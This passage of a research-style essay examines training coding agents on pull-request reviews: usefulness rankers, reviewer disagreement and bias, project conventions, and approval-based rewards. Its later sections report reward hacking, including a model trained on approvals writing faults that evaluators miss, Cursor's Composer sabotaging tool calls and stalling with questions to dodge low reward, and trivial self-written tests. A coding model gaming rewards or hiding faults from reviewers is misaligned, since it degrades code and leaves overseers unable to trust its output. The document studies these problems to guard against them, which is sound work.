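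With the ranker in place, 40% to 45% of the agent's comments led to a change by this measure, close to the 45% for comments by Atlassian's engineers. These rates don't show how many of the changes were coincidences. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 comments, 300 are useful, and the line later changes after 70% of the useful comments and 30% of the others. That gives 420 changed lines, half of them after useless comments. The total is also 420 if 400 comments are useful and the line changes after 90% of those and 10% of the others, but then only 60 of the changes follow useless comments. Measuring how often similar lines change without any comment would help to tell these cases apart, but Atlassian reports no such figure.

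The ranker also gets only the comment, not the code, so it would give "This turns 0 into 30" the same score whether the claim was true or false. It can learn that people usually act on comments about typos, for example, but it can't check whether there is a typo.

What the ranker learns may also depend on the project. When Atlassian extended the tool from a few of its repositories to all of them, the rate fell from about 40% to 33%. It recovered after Atlassian retrained the ranker on comments from all the repositories, which increased the training data from about 10,000 comments to 53,000.

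### Agents that stop responding

A useful comment can also go unanswered because nobody continues the work. Dao and colleagues call this "ghosting". They count a PR as ghosted if a person gave feedback, no new commit followed for more than 14 days, and the PR ended in rejection. The overall rate was 3.8%, though the paper leaves unclear whether this is a share of the 2,364 PRs with human feedback or only of the rejected ones. Codex had the highest rate (10.0%), followed by Claude (3.1%), Copilot (2.3%) and Devin (0.9%). PRs that were still open didn't count, so the true rates could be higher.

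The paper explains that agents fail when feedback is subjective, for instance when a reviewer says that a function "feels out of place in this file". This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The researchers noticed the pattern while inspecting small PRs that their prediction model had wrongly classified as safe. They didn't sort the feedback into subjective and objective and compare failure rates. Their measurements link failure more clearly to large changes across several parts of a project, submitted without a stated plan. Many agents also need a person to restart them after a review, so sometimes the person may have given up rather than the agent.

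If subjective comments lead to more abandonment, they will be rare in any collection of comment-patch pairs, because no patch follows them. A ranker trained like Atlassian's would also score such comments as useless, even when the reviewer was right.

### Treating silence as missing information

Suppose 200 of 1,000 patches are faulty, and reviewers flag 80 of the faulty ones. Labelling the other 920 patches as good would put 120 faulty patches among the good examples and make the fault rate appear to be 8% instead of 20%.

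A developer can instead leave the 920 unlabelled. Statisticians call this learning from positive and unlabelled data. (Confusingly, the "positive" examples here are the faults, because those are the ones that somebody has confirmed.) The developer trains a model to predict how likely reviewers are to flag a patch, and then corrects for the faults they miss:

chance of a fault = chance of a flag / share of faulty patches that reviewers flag

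Reviewers flag 80 of the 200 faulty patches, or 40%. If the model predicts a 12% chance that a patch will be flagged, the chance that the patch is faulty is 12 / 40, or 30%. The 40% has to come from a separate source, such as an audit.

The formula assumes that reviewers never flag a sound patch and that they are equally likely to flag every faulty one. The second assumption is especially doubtful. In the theory section's example, reviewers noticed 80% of wrong error messages but only 10% of race conditions. If 20% of one group of patches have a wrong message and 20% of an equally large group have a race condition, reviewers flag 16% of the first group and 2% of the second. They flag 45% of the faults overall, and dividing by 45% gives estimated fault rates of about 36% and 4%. The average is correct, but race conditions still appear one-eighth as common as wrong messages, when the two are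 equally common.

Another correction deals with which patches get a reviewer. Suppose a project has 500 small patches, of which 10% are faulty, and 500 large ones, of which 30% are faulty, so the overall fault rate is 20%. People review 20% of the small patches and 80% of the large ones, and for simplicity they find every fault in what they review:

| | Small patches | Large patches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
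| Reviewed | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Faulty among those reviewed | 10 | 120 | 130 |
| Weight (1 / chance of review) | 5 | 1.25 | |
| Weighted number of patches | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Weighted number of faulty patches | 50 | 150 | 200 |

Without weights, the fault rate estimated from the reviewed patches is 130 in 500, or 26%. With weights, it is 200 in 1,000, or 20%, which is correct. Training can use the same weights, so that each reviewed small patch counts four times as much as each reviewed large one.

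This works only if, among patches of the same size, faulty ones are no more likely to be reviewed than sound ones. If developers ask for help when they are unsure of a small patch, 20 of the 100 reviewed small patches might be faulty instead of 10, which would raise the weighted estimate to 25%. The weighting can't directly adjust for this because GitHub has no field that records how unsure a developer was.

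Weighting also requires every kind of patch to have a reasonable chance of review. If that chance is 1%, each reviewed patch gets a weight of 100, so a single mistaken comment counts a hundred times. In a project where nobody reviews agent PRs, there are no reviewed patches to weight, so someone would first have to review a random sample.

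## Reviewer disagreement and project conventions

Weighting can correct for patches that nobody reviewed, but it treats the existing reviews as correct, even though another maintainer might have decided differently or another project might have wanted different code. A study published in March 2026 by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, gives some idea of how much these differences matter.

### Patches that pass the tests but not the maintainers

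METR paid four active maintainers of three Python projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 AI-written PRs. Five models from 2024 and 2025 wrote the PRs, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The PRs addressed 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified, each of which comes with automated tests. The maintainers didn't know who had written each patch. They either accepted it or requested changes, and gave a reason.

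Because maintainers can be inconsistent, METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68% of these, so METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with a rate of 34%, for example, gets a score of 50%. On average, the maintainers' acceptance rate was 35 percentage points below the share of patches that passed the tests before this adjustment, and 24 points below it afterward. These gaps imply that about 58% of the models' patches passed the tests and that maintainers accepted about 23% before the adjustment.

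With only 47 human patches, the true baseline could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between roughly 16 and 29 points. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. The adjustment is a special case of the Rogan–Gladen formula from the theory section that allows for maintainers rejecting good patches but assumes they never accept bad ones. On the figures above, maintainers accepted about 39% of the AI patches that passed the tests, and dividing by the baseline of 0.68 gives 58%. If they also accepted 10% of bad patches (an invented rate), the share of good patches would be (39 − 10) / (68 − 10), or 50%.

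On average, the maintainers rated the human patches as 90% of the way to being ready, so many of the rejections were probably over small fixes. Some may reflect newer standards, since the issues were old. Either way, a second review would have changed about one in three of these merge labels.

The maintainers rejected AI patches for three main reasons: the patch didn't solve the issue, it broke other code, or its code was poor quality, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's standards. Claude Opus 4 got hardly more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were only in code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models.

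The agents had only one attempt at each patch, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback, so METR doesn't claim that agents can't pass review. A second attempt might have closed much of the gap, but only if the agents had acted on the maintainers' feedback. In a sample of 60 agent PRs, *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) found that additional commits didn't lead to a merge unless they directly addressed reviewers' concerns.

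### Opposing votes

Only one maintainer reviewed each patch in METR's study, so it can't show how often two maintainers disagree about the same patch. *Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores* (Hirao, McIntosh and colleagues, 2021) examines 49,694 reviews from OpenStack, which makes cloud software, and Qt, which makes a toolkit for building applications. Reviewers on both projects give positive or negative votes of different strengths. Between 15% and 37% of the patch revisions had both positive and negative votes. When the opposing votes were equally strong, the projects eventually merged 71% of the patches.

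In one Qt review, one reviewer approved the patch with a +2, and another blocked it with a −2 because they wanted it to cover more. The two reviewers argued for five days without agreeing. A month later the author, who had taken no part in the discussion, abandoned the patch and never submitted another to that part of Qt. The patch's merge label is 0, even though one reviewer approved it and the other objected only to its scope.

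Positive votes came first in 70% of the patches with opposing votes, so a developer who kept only the first vote would record most of these patches as approved. It would be better to keep every vote and train a model to predict how likely a reviewer is to approve. A patch with one vote each way would then be labeled as having a 50% chance of approval, which is more accurate than labeling it approved or rejected.

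### Who wrote the patch

Votes also depend on who reviewers think wrote the code. *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026) reports an experiment in which each participant reviewed four pieces of code. The researchers randomly assigned each piece a job title for its author (Level 1 or Principal) and a statement about whether the author had used AI. The job title biased the ratings, but the AI statement did not. The effect of the AI statement may depend on how familiar AI has become. *Automatic Bias Detection in Source Code Review* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which participants admitted to a bias about computer-generated code, although people had actually written the code.

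Agents may still be at a disadvantage in real projects. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compares 1,059 agent PRs with 953 human PRs that the same maintainers reviewed. Someone other than the author approved 35% of the agent PRs and 53% of the human ones. Approved PRs merged at almost the same rate in both groups (95% and 96%). The gap in approvals could mean that the agents' code was worse. But in one project, crewAI, maintainers merged a deletion a person submitted, while the same deletion stalled when a bot account submitted it. The code can't explain that difference, although timing might.

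Bias against groups of people can also vary by project. *Code Reviews in Open Source Projects* (2022) found significant gender bias in decisions to accept code in 13 of 14 datasets, with seven favoring men and six favoring women. In a pooled dataset, such biases could nearly cancel out but still distort the labels from almost every project. *On the Relationship Between the Developer's Perceptible Race and Ethnicity* (2021) found that submitters whom others would perceive as White had 6% to 10% higher odds of acceptance than those they would perceive as Hispanic or as Asian or Pacific Islander.

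Deleting authors' names from the training data doesn't remove these biases, because they have already affected the votes. A model that predicts approval without seeing names could still learn to penalize code that looks like an agent's.

### Stable differences between projects

A model can satisfy the conflicting requirements of two projects if it can identify which one it is working on, but it cannot satisfy two reviewers who want opposite things from the same patch. It is therefore useful to know how much of the variation in review outcomes lies between projects.

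Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, estimated this for agent PRs in AIDev, mainly for the time from opening a PR to merging or closing it. Suppose one project takes 1, 2 and 4 hours over three PRs and another takes 20, 40 and 80. On a logarithmic scale, the times vary equally within each project, and most of the variation is between the two. The intraclass correlation expresses this as a share:

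intraclass correlation = between-project variance / (between-project variance + within-project variance)

This share was 0.39 for agent PRs in 392 projects, after Russo adjusted for the agent, the PR's size and task, and the project's popularity, language, size and age. He then compared agent and human PRs in 280 projects, using a simpler adjustment that suited both. The share was 0.30 for agents (1.09 / (1.09 + 2.53)) and 0.17 for people (0.62 / (0.62 + 3.00)). It was also higher for agents on rejection (0.27 versus 0.13) and requests for changes (0.55 versus 0.43), although those figures use a different scale. Knowing the project therefore helps predict the outcome of an agent's PR more than that of a person's.

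These differences aren't all due to conventions. Even PR size, which the author determines before review, varied more between projects for agents than for people. Most projects also received PRs from only one agent, so some of the variation may come from differences between agents. Russo tried to test the effect of written policies on agent contributions, but only 7 of 316 projects had a policy in force when an agent PR arrived.

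METR's results by project are hard to interpret for a similar reason. The adjusted gap between tests and maintainers was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. The study had only one pytest maintainer, so the larger gap could reflect stricter project standards or one strict reviewer.

### Two projects with opposite naming rules

In a hypothetical training set, corrections come from two projects with incompatible naming conventions. North requires names like `read_timeout`, and South requires names like `get_timeout`. An agent submits 1,000 PRs to each and uses `get_` in 90% of them, regardless of the project. North's maintainers rename 900 functions to use `read_`, and South's maintainers rename 100 to use `get_`. The training examples don't identify which project each correction came from.

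Although the projects are the same size and equally strict, 90% of the corrections favor `read_`, because maintainers correct only the names that break their own rule. Under DPO, the best fit to these pairs multiplies the odds of `read_` over `get_` by 9^(1/β), or about 3.5 billion when β is 0.1. A real training run would stop far short of this, but the model would still write `read_` almost everywhere.

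| Training | Right name in North | Right name in South | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Imitating all 2,000 merged patches | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Preferring the corrections | Nearly 100% | Nearly 0% | 50% |
| Either method, with the project's rule in the input | Up to 100% | Up to 100% | Up to 100% |

No method can do better than 50% without information about the project, because every name that is right in one project is wrong in the other. Preference training only moves the errors from North to South. If the developer released this model and collected new corrections, nearly all would come from South, and training on them would push the model back towards `get_`.

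Pooling corrections from both projects works well for the bug. If both use 0 to mean "no timeout", the corrections that keep 0 as 0 are consistent, and each additional project adds useful data.

Once the input includes a line such as "Names of functions that read settings start with `read_`", the naming corrections stop contradicting each other. The model can learn to follow the stated rule, and might then handle a third project that uses `load_`. The project's name alone would also let the model distinguish North from South, but it wouldn't help with a project the model hadn't seen.

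### Giving the model the rules

Real projects have rules that contradict those of other projects. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) collected 823 mandatory rules from the contributor documentation of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. Only 12 of the rules closely resemble a rule in another project, and some conflict. For example, Django requires an issue number in the commit message, while Flask forbids one.

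Their benchmark, SWE-CC, checks each rule with a small program. Agents using four different models resolved about 83% of the issues but broke 43% of the rules that applied. The agents had a link to the documentation and an instruction to consult it, but they tried to open it in only 29% of runs and retrieved any of the rules in only 13%. When the researchers put the rules in a local file, the agents opened it in 92% of runs. Average compliance rose by about 9 points, to 66%, and the share of resolved issues hardly changed.

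The benefit depended on the type of rule. With one of the two agent programs in the test, compliance with rules about commits rose from 60% to 87%, while compliance with rules about programming style rose only from 84% to 85%. Models have presumably learned common Python style from their training data, but they can't guess how a particular project wants its commit messages. Compliance with rules about AI contributions, such as disclosing the use of AI, rose from 15% to only 27%, so having a rule in front of it doesn't ensure that an agent follows it. (Some recorded violations are probably false, since two annotators accepted only 87% of the 150 checking programs they inspected.)

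Many conventions aren't written down. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents RepoNorm, which extracts rules from a project's documents and also infers them from its code. In Jinja, a library for page templates, several functions return a special "undefined" value when they receive an empty list. RepoNorm turns this pattern into a proposed rule and looks for counterexamples. Because `sum` returns zero and `join` returns an empty string, it narrows the rule to functions that pick one element from a list, then checks again. It may also consult the project's history. In a sample of the rules it accepted, 86% were correct.

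He and colleagues tested the rules on 121 tasks with three lightweight models. Compliance with requirements for tests, documentation, change logs and style rose from 34% to 49% with DeepSeek V4 Flash, from 32% to 43% with Qwen 3.5 Flash and from 25% to 33% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Automatically written documentation about the same projects barely changed these figures, so the improvement didn't come merely from extra text about the projects. The share of tasks on which the models passed all the functional tests also rose by 6 to 9 percentage points, but this could be due to chance.

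### Rules from review comments

Reviewers' comments are another source of unwritten rules. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* describes how GA technologies, a Japanese real-estate technology company, turned old comments into rules for Kleene, its AI review tool. The company's system screened 3,579 comment threads for value and generality, then hid each remaining human comment and had a model review the same change up to three times. It was designed to write a rule only if the model never made the reviewer's point. The model missed the point in every attempt in 627 of the 974 threads tested (64%), as judged by a second model that compared the comments. In about a third of cases, a model could make the reviewer's point from the code alone, so the comment would have added little as training data.

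The researchers tracked the rules over 65 days of use. Of 464 rules that had a chance to be useful, Kleene cited 259 as the reason for a draft comment. It showed developers at least one such comment for 195 rules, and 94 had a recorded code change.

A rule that leads to a code change may include things the reviewer never wrote. In 12 rules, researchers found 56 clauses that later comments had relied on. Only 2 appeared explicitly in the original thread, 38 added something to what the reviewer wrote, and 16 had no source the researchers could find. In one thread, a reviewer asked for a limit on the number of ids in a request. The model that wrote the rule added the reason that without a limit, the work grows with each additional item. Two months later, Kleene used that reason to criticize a notification inside a loop. Crediting the reviewer for the resulting fix would overstate what the original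 comment contained.

In one experiment, the researchers gave a model either nothing, an original comment thread or the rule derived from it. In ten cases with a problem to report, the model found 3 problems with nothing, 8 with the thread and 10 with the rule. In five other cases, an exception applied, and the model wrongly demanded a change in 1, 4 and 2 of them, respectively. The thread was almost as useful as the rule for finding problems, but it may have led the model to overlook exceptions that the reviewer hadn't mentioned. The samples are tiny, and the people who built the tool also built the cases.

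The study also contains a real example of how pooling data across projects can mislead. A statistical model given only how long and how often each rule had been in use seemed to predict which rules would lead to code changes, with an AUC of 0.70 across all projects. Within individual projects, it did no better than chance. The pooled result reflected differences in how much each project used Kleene rather than differences in the quality of the rules.

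### Training for a project or a reviewer

A developer could also train a separate model for each project, or model each reviewer's preferences. No published study seems to compare either option with giving a model the rules, so the choice depends on what each requires.

Project-specific training needs a lot of data from one project. In the part of AIDev that Russo used, only 404 of 2,807 projects had at least ten agent PRs. At the rate Peralta and colleagues found, an average of less than one in ten merged PRs would include a reviewer's commit. Google and Meta have enough reviews to train models on their own code, but most projects don't.

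A compromise is to start from the average across projects and adjust it as evidence from one project accumulates. In the simplest version, the weight on a project's own average after *n* PRs is

weight = *n* / (*n* + within-project variance / between-project variance)

Using Russo's variances for how long agent PRs take, the weight is 30% after one PR and 75% after seven. Naming conventions are probably more consistent than waiting times, so a few examples might be enough to learn them. But if the project changes a convention, a model trained this way will keep following the old one until someone retrains the model. A rule in the model's input takes effect immediately, but this works only for preferences someone can state. Mathlib's maintainers have some that nobody has managed to put into words.

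Reviewer-specific terms address disagreement within a project. The developer trains a reward model to predict votes from three parts:

P(approve) = σ( general quality + project preference + reviewer preference )

Suppose Ana approves 80% of the patches she sees and Ben approves 50% of comparable ones. The reviewer term is then 1.39 higher for Ana than for Ben, which accounts for the difference in approval rates, so Ben's patches aren't rated as worse. The developer uses only the first two terms as the reward when training the coding model. The same approach could remove the effect of an author's job title.

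This works only if Ana and Ben review comparable patches. If Ben gets all the difficult networking code, he may approve fewer patches because they are worse. He may also reject more because only he notices race conditions. In that case, dropping his term would discard the most useful information in the dataset. And if a project has only one reviewer, like pytest in METR's study, the data can't separate the reviewer's preferences from the project's conventions.

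### Are conventions noise?

One could argue that a general coding model should learn nothing from conventions. Django's and Flask's rules about issue numbers can't both be the better way to write commit messages, and `read_timeout` works no better than `get_timeout`. On this view, a developer should keep the fix for how zero is handled and discard the rename.

But reviewers put much of their effort into making code consistent. *Does Code Review Promote Conformance?* (Sri-iesaranusorn, Kula and Ishio, 2021) compared 27,736 OpenStack patches before and after review and found that the revised versions tended to be more like code the project had already accepted. Some conventions also prevent bugs. In one of He and colleagues' examples, the Tiktoken library repairs certain malformed characters before it processes text. An agent added a new way to process text without this repair. The patch passed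 all 18 functional checks, but the new code would fail on text that the rest of the library can handle.

Other conventions reflect choices between two correct designs. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Design-Aware Code Review in the Linux Kernel*, describe a patch that could clear memory with either of two functions. One is faster, and the other gives the system more chances to switch to other work while it runs. Correctness tests can't show which is the better choice. The researchers estimate that 60% of review threads in the kernel's memory-management code involve a choice like this, and that 34% involve a problem that reviewers had discussed before. These figures are approximate because the researchers used language models to label the threads.

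The case for keeping conventions in the training data is stronger for an agent that has to work in real projects, if the training input includes the project's rules or the code that shows them. With that input, the rename in the timeout PR gives the model practice in adapting to a project. The rules also need to be current. Zhou and colleagues point out that an earlier design decision applies only if its conditions still hold in the current code, so a comment from 2021 may support a rule that the project no longer needs.

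## Training for approval instead of correctness

Even a model that has learned all of a project's rules trains only on what its reviewers notice. If a developer uses approval as the reward, the model gets full credit for any faulty patch that a reviewer approves. It can therefore get more approvals by writing fewer faults or by writing ones that are harder to see.

In a hypothetical project, 30% of an agent's patches are faulty. Reviewers catch 60% of the faulty patches and approve everything else, so they approve 82% of all patches. The table shows two ways training might change the agent.

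| | Before training | Half as many faults | Faults half as likely to be caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty patches | 30% | 15% | 30% |
| Faulty patches that reviewers catch | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| Patches approved | 82% | 91% | 91% |
| Patches both faulty and approved | 12% | 6% | 21% |
| Faulty share of approved patches | 15% | 7% | 23% |

The approval rate here is 1 − (fault rate × detection rate), so a rise in approval doesn't show which rate has fallen. Approval rises to 91% in both cases, but the number of bad patches that enter the project halves when the fault rate falls and nearly doubles when the detection rate falls.

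### How a hidden fault earns a reward

Many reinforcement learning methods have the model attempt the same task several times and compare the rewards:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely. Suppose an agent writes four patches for the timeout task. One correctly tests for `None`, and the reviewer approves it. Two contain an obvious `or 30`, so she spots the mistake and rejects them. The fourth makes the same mistake deep inside a long helper function, and she approves it. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training therefore reinforces the faulty patch she approved as strongly as the correct one.

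This can happen without the model intending to deceive. If it produces patches with well-hidden faults more often than correct ones, most of the patches that training reinforces will have hidden faults. If the reviewer misses the problem in all four patches, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

### Comments and edits miss the same faults

Comments and edits hold more information than an approval, but reviewers can comment on and fix only what they notice. In the hypothetical project, reviewers would comment on 180 faults in 1,000 patches before training and 90 afterwards, whether the agent had halved its faults or made them half as likely to be noticed. The number of fixes would fall in the same way. A developer who checked the approval rate against the comments would find that they agreed, and might wrongly take this as confirmation that the code had improved.

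Corrected code can also contain errors that the reviewer missed. If a maintainer fixes the agent's handling of zero but misses a race condition, both versions contain the race condition. Preference training on the two versions then provides no signal against it, and supervised fine-tuning on the corrected version trains the model to reproduce it.

Comments do have one advantage, which is that they can be turned into tests that check code the reviewer would have skimmed. For example, a test based on the comment about zero would also catch the mistake in the long helper function.

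### Random and systematic mistakes

Reviewers' mistakes don't always ruin training. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, give a formula for the expected reward that also allows for rejected good work. In terms of code review, it is

approval rate = share of sound patches approved − *J* × fault rate

where *J* is the share of sound patches approved minus the share of faulty patches approved. Before training, *J* is 1 − 0.4, or 0.6, which gives the 82% in the table. If the mistakes are random, the theory says that a model can still learn the right behavior as long as *J* is above zero. Even with the detection rate down to 30%, *J* would be 0.3. But the theory treats the error rates as constant, and the danger in the table is that training changes them.

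In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when mistakes in feedback follow a pattern that a model can learn. They trained small models to add and subtract decimals, and planted errors in the program that checked the answers. Moderate random errors slowed learning but hardly affected the final result. Rejecting correct answers written in a certain format also only delayed learning, because the model learned to avoid that format.

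Wrongly accepting answers did more harm. When the checker accepted answers that were merely close, the models stopped improving early, and by about step 50 the checker was accepting nearly every wrong answer. When it accepted anything containing the word "python", the models began to write Python-like code with made-up output, and their accuracy fell almost to zero. Accepting answers for containing the word "Certainly" did less damage, because a model can say "Certainly" and still do the sum.

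The checker's error rate before training didn't predict these outcomes. Accuracy could collapse even when the checker had accepted very few wrong answers at the start. The experiments with patterned errors are probably the better guide to code review, because reviewers' oversights also follow patterns, such as missing race conditions more often than wrong error messages. The comparison is limited, since code review differs from arithmetic and maintainers don't approve a patch because it contains a particular word.

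### Students who judged programs

No public experiment seems to have trained a coding agent directly on pull request approvals. The code review passage in the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) covers reinforcement learning for tasks such as writing missing pull request descriptions. One obstacle to training on approvals is the amount of reviewing required. A fairly small training run in a study of test-based rewards, described below, produced 10,240 patches (80 steps, 16 tasks per step and eight attempts per task). Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take about 1,700 hours. A developer would more likely train a reward model on old approvals, and that model would miss the same kinds of problems the reviewers missed.

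The best-known evidence from programming is now old. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's judgments supply the reward. The study used a 7-billion-parameter model and programming puzzles from the APPS benchmark, which has an average of 34 tests per puzzle.

The researchers had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they used simple tests as a substitute. People in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. Based on this, the researchers gave the model a reward of 1 if its program passed the puzzle's two simplest tests, and 0 otherwise. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, compared with 0.63 between two people's verdicts.

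Ten students then judged programs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. They had ten minutes for each program, could run it on their own tests, and earned more for correct verdicts. Training barely changed how many programs were correct, but the students approved 14.3 percentage points more of them. Their verdicts were wrong 45.7% of the time, up from 31.3%. On puzzles the model failed both before and after training, they approved 47.9% of the wrong programs, up from 29.6%, so their detection rate fell from about 70% to 52%, much as in the last column of the table.

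The students were at least as careful with the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them and writing slightly more tests. But those programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching, and the model avoided the kinds of code that students checked first for errors. In one example, the original model's program passed 58.1% of the benchmark's tests, but its layout was clear enough that the evaluators saw the missing case without running it. The trained model's program passed 32.6% of the benchmark's tests, but it passed all three tests the evaluators wrote.

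### Objections to the experiment

The reward came from two easy tests, not from human approvals, so the experiment shows what happens when a model trains on an imitation of hurried reviewers. The evaluators were also students judging self-contained puzzles, not maintainers who knew the surrounding code. With only ten evaluators, the increase in their error rates was barely significant (*p* = 0.049).

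Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found further problems in the code. The training program cut off roughly 30% to 35% of the puzzle descriptions and limited answers to 384 tokens. The token limit may have encouraged the model to write dense programs that are harder to read, regardless of whether it was trained for approval.

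Chandna and colleagues' strongest evidence concerns the study's other task, answering questions about long stories. In 86% to 88% of cases, the model hadn't received enough of the story to determine the answer, and the reward model hadn't received the story at all. When they corrected both problems and used a newer model, accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. They say Wen and colleagues regard the limited information as part of the design, meant to imitate people without time to check everything.

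Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model or repeat the human study, and no one else seems to have. They accept that optimizing for human feedback can create an incentive to mislead. Wen and colleagues also report one result that the length limits don't easily explain. When they rewarded a model for passing all the tests instead of only the two simplest, it wrote more correct programs and misled the students far less. If that run had the same length limits, as seems likely, the weak reward must have contributed to the effect, but it is uncertain how much.

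*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar result outside programming. In its study of assistants that, for example, describe products in a marketplace, RLHF increased both evaluators' satisfaction and the amount of misleading language.

### Cursor's live training

Cursor has trained its coding model on the behavior of real users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor releases a version of the model, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model and runs it on a set of evaluations. If the new version shows no significant regression, Cursor releases it and starts again.

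In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The company reported these figures itself, without error margins, and they come from people working in an editor rather than from PR review. They are also consistent with both explanations in the table, because if the agent writes the faulty `get_timeout` and nobody notices, the edit stays in the code and the user doesn't complain.

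Composer also found two ways to avoid a low reward. The first was to make broken tool calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because Cursor initially discarded any example that contained one. If success earned 1 and failure earned −1 (the actual values aren't public), a real attempt with a 20% chance of success would earn −0.6 on average, while a discarded example would earn 0. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

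In the second, subtler case, part of the reward depended on the model's edits, so the model could avoid losing reward for a bad edit by not making one. Composer began to ask clarifying questions when an edit looked risky. Some of these questions are useful, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too many, and the share of responses with edits would have kept falling sharply. The engineers noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

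Both shortcuts exploited gaps in how Cursor collected data and calculated rewards, and neither shows that Composer learned to fool users about the quality of its code. Google's comment-resolution model learned comparable shortcuts just from imitating people's edits. Training on pull requests could leave the same gaps. If the dataset drops PRs that close without a review, an agent does better by submitting something nobody reviews than by risking a rejection. If the reward depends only on the share of PRs approved, an agent can raise its score by attempting only easy changes.

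Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking less likely to succeed, because people with work to do complain when the model cheats. This is convincing for failures that users can see, like a broken tool call or a question in place of an edit, but much less so for a race condition that appears months later, since Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour. Jackson and colleagues also expect feedback on longer tasks to be rarer but clearer, because the user will judge a finished result. Pull request reviewers already judge finished patches, and they still miss faults.

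### Tests the model cannot see

The most obvious remedy is to reward the model for passing tests that it can't read. Hidden tests reveal problems that visible ones miss. In *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark of long programming tasks, both strong and weak models scored close to the maximum on the visible tests, and only the hidden tests separated them. Stronger models had a smaller gap between the two scores, but even the best model had one.

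Hidden tests also miss errors. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, audited the tasks in SWE-Gym, a collection of GitHub issues in which hidden tests decide the reward. They counted a passing patch as wrong only if two language models judged it incorrect and a script showed that it broke something that used to work. Even by this cautious rule, 26.1% of 1,854 distinct passing patches were wrong, and another 37.3% were unclear.

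The researchers then trained one model with the original tests and another with extra tests that caught about a quarter of the wrong patches. The extra tests hardly changed what the model learned. In the two runs they could compare, the model trained with the extra tests passed them only 0.4 and 1.8 percentage points more often than the other model would have. Scores on held-out tasks didn't change detectably, though the tests for those tasks would also accept some wrong patches.

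The same experiment gives some evidence against the pessimistic column of the table. The extra tests rejected about 19% of the first model's passing patches throughout training. That share should have risen if the model had been learning to exploit the gaps in its tests. The runs lasted only 80 steps, and the extra tests looked only for certain faults, but a flawed reward evidently doesn't always make a model's mistakes harder to catch.

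Tests can also reject correct patches. In one SWE-Gym task, the issue called for a deprecation warning without specifying the text, but the hidden test required the project's exact sentence. Four attempts in one group failed only because of their wording. Repairing or replacing such tasks improved the trained model by 2.4 and 2.7 points on two benchmarks. Developers who add tests should therefore check that the tests accept every correct patch.

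METR found that maintainers reject many patches that pass hidden tests, so these tests can't fully replace reviewers. Hidden tests alone don't prevent reward hacking either. Cursor reports that Composer 2.5 found unexpected shortcuts in synthetic tasks whose reward came from tests.

### Auditing what reviewers approved

An audit can show whether the agent has halved its faults or made them less noticeable, which the approval rate can't. If someone carefully checks 100 approved patches from the invented project, they should find about 7 faulty ones in the first case and about 23 in the second. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

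The auditor must do more than read the patch again, or the audit will miss the same faults as the review. Zhang and colleagues required a script that showed the failure. When two of the researchers judged 15 of the wrong patches without knowing the verdicts, one called 10 of them incorrect and the other 12. Either they overlooked some of the damage or they disagreed that it mattered. (An AI reviewer could help with the search, but it has biases of its own.)

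Audits also need repeating, because Egashira and colleagues' results suggest that a detection rate measured before training may be a poor guide to the rate afterwards. A developer who assumed that reviewers still caught 60% of faults would calculate from the 9% rejection rate that the fault rate was 9 / 60, or 15%, even if the true rate were still 30%.

### Penalties for faults found later

Another option is to deduct points if a fault turns up after the merge. Suppose an approval earns 1 point, a fault found later subtracts 2, and half of the approved faults come to light. An approved faulty patch then earns an average of 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0. In the invented project, the average reward is 0.70 before training. It rises to 0.85 if the agent halves its faults but stays at 0.70 if the agent only makes them less noticeable, so the agent no longer gains by hiding faults.

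However, faults that reviewers can't see may also take users longer to find. If users find only 10% of these faults, each approved faulty patch receives an average reward of 0.8. The overall average is then about 0.87, and hiding faults yields a slightly higher reward than avoiding them. Late penalties also arrive after the developer has replaced the model that wrote the patch. Jackson and colleagues prefer feedback on the current version because they expect older data to make training harder and over-optimization more likely.

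No published experiment seems to have tested late penalties on a coding agent, but a related one gives a reason for caution. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) had a model write tests for a programming problem and then write code to pass them. The model earned a reward for writing correct tests, even if they covered very little. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write trivial tests that its code could easily pass. Its reward was high, but its code did badly on held-out tests.

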